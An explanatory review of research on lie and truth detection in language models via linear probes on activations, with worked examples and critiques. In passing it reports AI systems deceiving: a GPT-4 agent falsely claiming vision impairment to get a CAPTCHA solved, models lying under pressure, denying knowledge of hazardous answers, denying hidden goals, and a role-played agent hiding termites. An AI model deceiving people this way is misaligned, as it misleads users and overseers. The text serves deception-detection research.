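# Can geometric structure in model representations reveal truthfulness or deception?

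## Activations, directions, and what is meant by truth, honesty and deception

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it first turns into long lists of numbers. Since about 2022, researchers have searched those numbers for signs that a statement is true or that the model is lying. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where true and false statements often fall in different regions that a simple classifier can tell apart. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and one practical reason for it is to detect deception. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be vision-impaired. That agent had written its plan to lie in a scratchpad, where people could read it. When a model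 writes down no such plan, its internal numbers might be the next best evidence.

Researchers disagree about what the two regions correspond to. One candidate is truth, which differs from honesty because a speaker can say something false without lying, or deceive without saying anything false.

### From a sentence to a point

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025)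 collected activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each of these activations has 4,096 numbers.

The sentence "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." is about eight tokens long, so a model with several dozen layers produces a few hundred activations when processing it, and a researcher has to choose which to study. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark chose the layer 15 activation at the full stop. They did so after copying activations from a true sentence into the model's processing of a false one and finding that copies made at the end of the sentence shifted the model's output between TRUE and FALSE. The exact token matters, because when they used the last word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes grouped by word, with sentences ending in "China" together whether they were true or not.

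Conversations have more token positions from which to take activations, and papers differ in which they use. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, score every token of a reply and average the scores. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, average the activations over the reply at the model's middle layer and score that average. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, because the marker is the same in every sample and carries little meaning of its own. To choose a layer, they train a classifier at each one and keep the earliest that does best on held-out data, usually one in the middle of the network.

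### Scoring a point

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as true or false. The usual kind is linear:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant that sets the boundary between "false" and "true". A positive score means "true". Since w has as many entries as h, it is a direction in the same space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) use "truth direction" to mean a direction along which true and false statements separate.

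Two common ways to get w are logistic regression and the difference of means. Logistic regression adjusts w and b step by step until 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The difference of means is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, and it needs no iterative fitting.

Suppose activations had only two entries. The following six points are invented.

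| Statement | Label | h | w·h | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (3, 2) | 13 | 1.5 |
| Cairo is in Egypt. | true | (5, 3) | 21 | 9.5 |
| Lima is in Peru. | true | (4, 4) | 20 | 8.5 |
| Denver is in Vietnam. | false | (1, 2) | 7 | −4.5 |
| Oslo is in Chile. | false | (2, 0) | 6 | −5.5 |
| Rome is in Kenya. | false | (0, 1) | 2 | −9.5 |

The true points average (4, 3) and the false ones (1, 1), so w = (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2). The Paris sentence then projects to 3×3 + 2×2 = 13. The true statements project to 18 on average and the false ones to 5. A threshold halfway between is 11.5, which makes b = −11.5, and all six come out on the right side. (Strictly, a projection also divides by the length of w, here √13. Al Zami and colleagues do this; it rescales the numbers and leaves their order alone.)

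Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions, and Marks and Tegmark give a reason to prefer the difference of means, the simpler method. Truth may vary along one direction while an unrelated property, such as topic, varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression fits the best boundary, so in this case it tilts w to cancel the interference from topic. The tilted w classifies well but no longer points in the direction along which truth varies, whereas the difference of means does. To classify new data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark tilt the boundary deliberately. They take w to be the difference of means and replace it with Σ⁻¹w, where the matrix Σ describes how the points scatter around their class averages. In the earlier example, the scatter is equal in all directions, so this correction would change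 only the scale of w.

Probes can be much larger than this. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train a small transformer, the kind of network language models use, on activations from six layers and many tokens at once.

A probe only reads activations, so researchers also intervene on the model while it runs. In steering, they add a multiple of w to the activations and check whether the output changes. In the example, adding w to the average false point (1, 1) gives the average true point (4, 3).

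Ablation removes the direction w. The researcher scales w to length one, giving u, and replaces h with h − (u·h)u, so that every point has the same score. If the output then changes, some later step in the model probably depended on the component of h along that direction.

### Measuring a probe

A probe's success on its training set proves little. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens note that their training sets have fewer examples than an activation has entries, so a plane separating the two classes almost always exists, however the examples are labeled. A better test is transfer, meaning how well the probe works on another dataset without retraining.

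The probe from the table can be applied to five invented statements about Spanish vocabulary. The three true statements are at (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), and score 2.5, 3.5 and −0.5 respectively. The two false ones are at (4, 0) and (1, 1), and score 0.5 and −6.5. Two measures summarize the result.

AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Three true and two false statements make six true-false pairs. The probe orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly (−0.5 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than not.

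Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the probe classifies correctly. Here the probe correctly classifies two of three true statements and one of two false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.58. Averaging the two shares gives both classes equal weight, even when one is much more common. If 95 of 100 replies are honest, a detector that calls every reply honest has an accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

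Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC, so the two can differ greatly. If all five scores fell by 10, as might happen if the new statements came in an unfamiliar format, their order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the probe would classify every statement as false, and its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5.

Something similar happens with real models. Al Zami and colleagues worked with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. In the hardest part of the benchmark, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that other tests show it can answer. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, read at layer 20, has an AUROC of 0.12 on those denials, so in 88% of pairs of one lie and one honest answer, it rates the honest answer as more likely to be the lie. A probe trained in the same way at the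 middle layer ranks these lies well, but it catches none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC and still be useless at the threshold chosen for it.

Some studies remove the threshold problem. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens shift every dataset so that its average lies at the origin, which isolates the direction. They point out that this can't be done with a single reply in practice. Even with the shift, probes trained on plain statements transferred poorly to longer conversations where small talk follows a falsehood, though they transferred well to short conversations that end on one.

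### Five things a probe might track

Suppose a probe does transfer. Its score could still follow any of five properties, which often go together.

One question is whether a statement is true. The answer depends on the statement and the world, regardless of who wrote the statement. Marks and Tegmark limit their claims to this sense of truth and to simple declarative sentences.

Another property is whether the model's own answer is correct, which also depends on the question. Marks and Tegmark distinguish this from truth, because "What country is Paris in? France" contains a correct answer but is not a statement that can be true or false. They also distinguish truth from obedience. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt has followed its instructions, even though the statement is false.

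Belief is harder to define, and some philosophers doubt that language models have any. Working definitions are based on behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to lie. They ask the question three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict.

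Honesty depends on whether a model's reply matches what the model believes. Al Zami and colleagues call a statement a lie when the model asserts something it believes is false. The words alone are not enough to identify a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one was trained to have it, so that model's denial is a lie and the other's is honest. On their definition, a dishonest statement can be true if the model is wrong about the facts and says the opposite of what it believes.

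Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Deception doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

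An invented example shows how the five can differ. A chatbot sells used cars, including one that was in a collision in 2023 and passed an inspection in March. A buyer wants to know whether that car has ever been in an accident. The top row applies the probe to the buyer's sentence, and the other rows apply it to the chatbot's reply.

| What the probe reads | Statement true? | Model's answer correct? | Model believes the statement? | Reply matches belief? | Means to mislead? |
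|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer: "So it's never been in an accident." The chatbot replies that it has. | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| "No accidents", from a record that omits the collision | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| "It passed its inspection in March", with the collision on record | yes | no, it dodges the question | yes | yes | yes |
| "Never had a scratch", as a crooked dealer in a sketch the buyer asked for | no | no | no | no | no |
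| "No accidents", with the collision on record | no | no | no | no | yes |

A perfect detector of false statements would flag every row except the remark about the inspection, which is one of the two attempts to deceive. A perfect detector of dishonesty would flag the sketch and the plain lie, and a perfect detector of deception would flag the inspection remark and the plain lie. Probes are seldom trained on data that distinguishes these three properties. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used statements whose truth their models very likely knew, and for such statements "true" and "believed" are the same label.

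People would fill in the row for the sketch differently. von Klinski and colleagues would count the line as a lie, because they measure lying against what the model says in its default role as an assistant, and because a falsehood can harm a user regardless of what produced it. Smith and colleagues compare role-play to acting, where the performer knowingly says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction.

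Other papers also use "lie" loosely. Ren and colleagues include an intent to mislead in their definition of lying, but they build it into their scenarios rather than checking for it in each case. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave intent out of theirs. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens say they use "lie" for any falsehood. An AUROC for "lie detection" can therefore be computed against any of three different labels.

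The distinctions also appear in measurements. Ren and colleagues studied 27 models available by early 2025 and found that those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

### Where researchers part

Marks and Tegmark hold that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction that a probe can read. Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still no lie detector for language models*) and, more recently, von Klinski and colleagues object that many probes track something that was only correlated with truth in their training data, such as how likely the text is or whether a reply follows its instructions. Smith and colleagues, and Berger, argue that honesty and deception depend on a model's beliefs and aims, so even a probe that detected truth perfectly could not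 establish whether a model is being honest or deceptive.

These positions are not all rivals. Marks and Tegmark leave deception outside their claim, so they and Smith and colleagues could both be right. The disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. Is there one truth direction for all topics and kinds of statement, or does a negated sentence, for instance, need its own?
2. Do other features of the geometry say more than a single direction can?
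3. Does the model use the direction when it answers, or is the information merely there for a probe to find?
4. Do probes trained on deceptive replies respond to deception, or to the settings in which researchers provoke it?
5. How does anyone know that a test case is a lie? Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that a fair test needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and that many existing test models fail this requirement.
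6. What further evidence would allow a step from a geometric finding to the claim that a model is honest, or aligned with what its developers intend?

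## The case that models have a readable truth direction

The view that language models represent truth starts from an argument about next-word prediction. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) consider what would follow the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth." The next words are likely to correct it, for instance by adding that people used to believe this. After "The Earth orbits the sun," the text is more likely to move on to other planets. A model needs some record of whether the preceding sentence was true to predict both continuations well. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a classifier should be able to find that record in the model's activations.

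The argument allows for models that write falsehoods. A model picks one word at a time and can't take a word back. Given "Pluto is the smallest", the version of GPT-4 available in March 2023 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the largest dwarf planets. Few correct endings remained after "smallest". A model in this position might represent its sentence as false only once the sentence is complete.

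### Testing on an unseen topic

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they used tables, writing a true sentence from one row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and making it false by substituting a value from another row. They ran the sentences through two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. Then they trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

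At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA2, where guessing gives 50%. LLaMA2's figures ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because its training text contained more about cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model. OPT also reached only 54% when Azaria and Mitchell showed it a few labeled examples and asked it whether statements were true. OPT's activations therefore held information that was missing from its answers, although OPT was a small model and bad at answering such questions.

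Memorization can't explain the result either. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, the classifier fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

They also considered whether the classifier was only measuring sentence probability. OPT assigned "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mainly because longer sentences have lower probabilities. Yet the classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90. This handful of examples rules out only raw sentence probability, which nobody would expect to track truth across sentences of different lengths.

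The method did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its accuracy was at most 64%, rising to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of those sentences to choose a better threshold. GPT-4 got 84% right when asked which sentences were true. Researchers still use the classifier. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the one with the highest score.

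### Searching without labels

If people label a common misconception as true, a classifier trained on their labels can learn to reproduce the mistake, and on questions that people can't check, there are no labels to learn from. A few months before Azaria and Mitchell's paper, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They replaced the labels with the logical fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

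Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The model processes both versions. All the x⁺ activations share whatever the word "Yes" contributes, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average x⁺ activation from each of them, and do the same for x⁻. They then look for a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p of being true, by minimizing this quantity over all the questions:

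(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left-hand term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation, but a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also meets this condition. The right-hand term measures confidence. It is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is zero, which a probe could achieve by giving every statement a probability of 0. Both terms are zero only when the probe gives one version a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

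| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same sum. The method finds an axis but can't determine which end is "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better accuracy. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the true end without labels. The two versions of a question also differ in properties other than truth, and critics later proved that many other features can satisfy the same loss.

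Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test data. For the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time. Picking the answer the model rated more probable gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. Probes also transferred between tasks. One trained only on Amazon reviews, where the question is whether a review is positive, averaged 71.8% over the datasets.

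The gain varied a lot between models. GPT-J was the only one of the six built purely to continue text, as today's chatbots are. It reached 61.7%, well below the 78.1% reached with labels.

The result closest to lie detection involved misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each test question, hoping the model would imitate them. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with a model that outputs one answer and represents another, but the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

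### Ruling out likely text

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on sentences containing "not", and that contrast-consistent search had similar problems. These failures are the evidence for their objection that such probes track only a correlate of truth. Marks and Tegmark responded by writing cleaner sets of statements. The statements within each set follow one template, so little varies apart from truth, while the sets differ from one another in topic and grammar. They include locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary, comparisons of numbers, negations of the first two, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

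They were similarly careful within each set. For example, they made false city statements by drawing wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise a statement ending in "China" would have been more likely to be true than one ending in a country with few large cities.

The main rival explanation was that probes detect likely text. In the Spanish set, a statement's truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, so a detector of likely text would do very well there. Negation reverses the relationship, with correlations of −0.89 for negated Spanish statements and −0.63 for negated city statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false.

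Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 text fragments that make no factual claim. Each ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the Spanish statements, but did worse than chance where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements did not have this problem with negated statements, provided that their training data included negation. This is better evidence than Azaria and Mitchell's examples because Marks and Tegmark could compare the truth and probability explanations in cases where they lead to opposite predictions.

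Their most striking transfer result comes from probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding sentences with "smaller". In the two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, these probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, whether they were trained with logistic regression, the difference of means or contrast-consistent search. The two sets of statements differ in both subject and sentence pattern, so it is hard to name a feature that would carry over other than truth or something very close to it.

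Probes also transferred better in larger models. That larger models know more facts is unsurprising, but a probe trained on one topic can only work on another if the model arranges both along a similar direction, which more knowledge doesn't guarantee. The number comparisons show the arrangement changing with size. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most:

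- In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements form clusters according to the words in them, such as "eighty".
- In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate, but those with "larger" do so in the opposite direction from those with "smaller".
- In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separate in the same direction.

A feature such as "the first number is bigger" would produce the middle picture, because it goes with truth in sentences about "larger" and with falsehood in sentences about "smaller". Marks and Tegmark interpret this to mean that small models represent surface properties of a sentence, and that more abstract properties, possibly including truth, appear as models grow. When they shifted activations along the directions they had found, the models changed which statements they labeled true or false.

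### Repairing the failure on negation

Training on negated statements helped, but Marks and Tegmark didn't establish why. The model might have had one truth direction that their first probes missed, or separate directions for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal*, answer this with an equation for where a statement's activation lies:

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

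Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset, with negated statements treated as a separate dataset. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

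Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on affirmative statements only. The true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P, so the difference of means points along t_G + t_P. The researcher then tries the probe on negated statements. Relative to their own average, these lie at τ(t_G − t_P), and the probe scores them by

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The terms that mix t_G with t_P cancel, so the result depends only on which vector is longer. If t_G is longer, true negated statements still score above false ones, though by a smaller margin than for affirmative statements. If the lengths are equal, every negated statement scores zero. If t_P is longer, false negated statements score above true ones.

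For example, let t_G = (1, 0), with length 1, and t_P = (0, 2), with length 2. The affirmative probe is then (1, 2). If we take μ as the origin for simplicity, four statements about Paris give the following results.

| Statement | τ | p | Point | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Kenya. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
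| Paris is not in Kenya. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe classifies the first two statements correctly but gets both negated ones wrong. The score of ±3 matches the formula, since 1² − 2² = −3. A probe along t_G gets all four right.

In the table, the second coordinate is positive for both sentences that mention Paris with France and negative for both that mention Paris with Kenya, which suggests that t_P represents whether the city and country belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims about them. Marks and Tegmark had already proposed such a feature, which they called "close association", to explain a pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In the model's early layers, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite to the corresponding direction for their negations. The two directions are at right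 angles around layer 12 and line up in later layers. The equation gives the same sequence if t_P starts longer than t_G and ends shorter.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this problem. The t_P terms cancel in the average, so the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements points along t_G alone. Bürger and colleagues estimate both vectors at once by fitting the equation to the measured activations, then test them on a topic left out of the fitting. In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, t_G separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with true statements scoring higher, whether affirmative or negated. Along t_P, the AUROC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts. Along the direction learned from affirmative statements alone, true and false negated statements overlap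 instead of reversing order, which suggests that the two vectors have similar lengths in that layer. Their relative lengths could well differ in other layers, and later researchers have repeated the test layer by layer.

Similar pairs of directions appeared in versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B. No prominent third direction appeared when the data also included German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or". But the two directions capture only part of the difference between true and false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a probe could still tell true statements about cities from false ones, but it no longer worked on other topics. Models therefore seem to have topic-specific features that correlate with truth, as well as the general one.

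Their classifier scores a statement along t_G and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, because the two kinds of sentence need slightly different thresholds. The table compares its accuracy with that of three other methods trained on the same mixture of statements.

| Method | Unseen topics | Lies in role-play scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
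| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

On unseen topics, ordinary logistic regression does just as well, so the classifier's performance there comes from the balanced training data. The classifier does better than logistic regression in the role-play scenarios, which are also the most ambitious test in this line of work. In one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays an estate agent selling a house with termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. In a matching version, the house has no termites. Nothing in the training data looked like this, and 94% is a remarkable result for a probe trained only on simple facts.

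This result has two limitations. Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand, and the accuracy covers only the 104 he considered unambiguous. The lies also contradict facts stated in the prompt, so a detector of false statements would catch them too.

### Why next-word training might produce a truth direction

A model's training text contains many falsehoods and no labels marking which sentences are true. A model would not need a general truth direction just to learn which statements are most common. Two proposals for how such a direction arises rely on the fact that true statements tend to occur together.

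*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument on similarities between accurate sources. An encyclopedia and a news agency cover different subjects, but both are usually accurate, and they have similar styles and agree on facts. A conspiracy website differs from both. If a model learns to recognize the accurate group, which the paper calls a truthful persona, it can predict what a member of the group would write on a subject where the model has never seen that member write.

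Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe on the model's representation of the question alone predicted, with up to about 70% accuracy, whether the model's answer would be truthful. The model had not yet answered, so the probe must have been using something in the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest it was the question's style or a false assumption built into it.

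They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% when another model judged them, and from 32% to 58% when people did. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such rise. This fits the idea of a persona that governs answers on every subject. One simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer "no", since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error.

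Joshi and colleagues found cleaner evidence using an artificial arithmetic task. They invented operators that each had a "true" and a "false" meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. They then trained a small transformer to predict equations written by invented authors. In one version of the data, some authors were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. In another, each author was right about a different set of operators, so no group of authors was truthful in general. Probes that predicted whether the model would answer truthfully generalized better to new operators in the first version. In the second, results varied widely from run to run.

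A further probe showed that the small model computed both the true and the false answer for every author, and apparently selected one afterwards. If large models do the same, a true answer could be present in the activations while the model writes a false one, which is what lie detectors of this kind are meant to detect.

In this arithmetic world, a label in front of each equation identified its author. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truth direction can form without any such clue. Its explanation is close to Azaria and Mitchell's original argument, but precise enough to test. If falsehoods tend to appear near other falsehoods, knowing whether the last statement was true helps predict the next one.

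Their artificial text consists of two subject-and-answer pairs, such as "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the first pair is correct, "Tokyo" is almost certain to follow "Japan". A model that ignores the first pair can only give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ. With very many possible answers, the benefit of checking the first pair is the entropy of ρ, −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per text. This is 1 bit when half of the texts are correct and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

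In the simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyze, with a single layer, the check works by subtraction:

1. On reading "France", the model recalls "Paris" and adds it to the running vector.
2. On reading the answer that is actually there, it subtracts that answer. If the answer is "Paris", the two cancel. If it is "Rome", both remain, so the vector is longer.
3. A normalization step, which transformers routinely include, rescales every vector to the same length. A short vector grows in the process, which amplifies whatever else it contains, including the model's prediction for "Japan".

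The model therefore becomes more confident in its memorized facts after a true statement and less confident after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a plane separates true from false statements only after normalization. In this small setting, a truth direction is a by-product of adjusting confidence.

In a version where the model also learned its own word vectors and 99% of texts were correct, training had two phases. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps. It kept answering from memory, even after false statements, until about step 7,500, when a truth direction appeared abruptly and the model became less confident after false statements. The direction still formed when 99.9% of texts were correct, but not when all of them were. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same phases. Each saw only one kind of fact,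 such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show why a direction would carry over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary.

The evidence from real text and real models is more limited. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, events marked as certainly false appear together about twice as often as expected by chance. But those labels mark events that an article reports as not having happened, not false claims made by the article. The test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The model assigned the correct ending of a sentence less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones. Unlike the misleading prompts of Burns and colleagues, this comparison keeps the format the same and changes only the truth of the preceding sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, and don't expect large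 models to use exactly the same one.

Both accounts limit what "truth" can mean in "truth direction". In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial text, the true answer is the one that most often follows a subject, and in Joshi and colleagues' account, it is whatever the reliable-looking authors agree on. A misconception shared by encyclopedias and newspapers would fall on the true side in either case. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because they used only uncontroversial statements.

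## The case that probes read correlates of truth

Common belief is one of many properties that coincide with truth on uncontroversial statements. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe could be detecting any of these properties, and that high accuracy on such statements can't show which. Their first evidence came from adding "not" to statements.

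### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA-30b, which has 33 billion parameters. They then negated some of the sentences about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers they tried.

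| Training sentences | Test sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, other topics | Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Affirmative, other topics | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative, all topics, plus negated companies (for facts) or negated facts (for companies) | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Classifiers trained only on affirmative sentences mostly did worse than guessing on negated ones. Reversing the answers of a classifier that gets 37% of negated facts right would make 63% of them right, so the classifier is responding to something in the sentences. One candidate is the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

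The bottom row is more surprising, because those classifiers had trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on other negated sentences. But for the facts, only 550 of roughly 16,600 training sentences were negated. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, as Bürger and colleagues did later, largely removes the failure. The choice of layers may also have contributed to the failure. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60 because they expected a judgment about truth to form late. One reader of their forum post, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, replied that middle layers handle abstract features better, and another reported that the best layer for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B was the 22nd of 80.

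### Many properties, one set of labels

The general argument doesn't depend on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to an image classifier trained only on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. A researcher can fix this by adding photos of cows on beaches. Researchers training a truth probe have fewer examples to choose from, because someone has to label every sentence correctly. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", along with many of the questions where people most want to know what a model believes.

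Among the sentences that remain, true ones tend to be easy to verify online, socially acceptable to say and commonly believed. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could read and still do well on Azaria and Mitchell's data. The invented sentences below show whether three such properties can be distinguished from truth, and how.

| Sentence | True? | True and affirmative? | Commonly believed? | Accepted by experts? |
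|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Kenya. | no | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Kenya. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | no | no | yes | no |

A dataset that contains only sentences like the two at the top can't distinguish the four columns. Negated sentences rule out "true and affirmative", and misconceptions rule out "commonly believed". Sentences that rule out "accepted by experts" are much harder to find, because whoever writes the labels usually takes them from experts.

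Doubtful labels can also favor probes that read correlates of truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann don't consider clearly true. If that label is wrong, a probe that reads "appears in many textbooks" will score higher than one that reads truth.

### Consistency without labels

Contrast-consistent search avoids these restrictions because it uses no labels. Burns and colleagues proposed it on the assumption that few features other than truth would satisfy its consistency condition. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran it on plain sentences and their negations, the loss came close to zero but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the method counts whichever end of the axis does better. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and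 negated ones 0.04, so it had achieved a low loss by detecting negation.

Subtracting each group's average activation is meant to prevent this. It does so for a linear probe, because the probe's average score is then the same for both groups. But this probe was a small neural network, which can pick up other differences between the groups. Linear probes did no better, reaching 53% to 56% accuracy according to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Their loss was again near zero, so they must have found some other feature that had little to do with truth.

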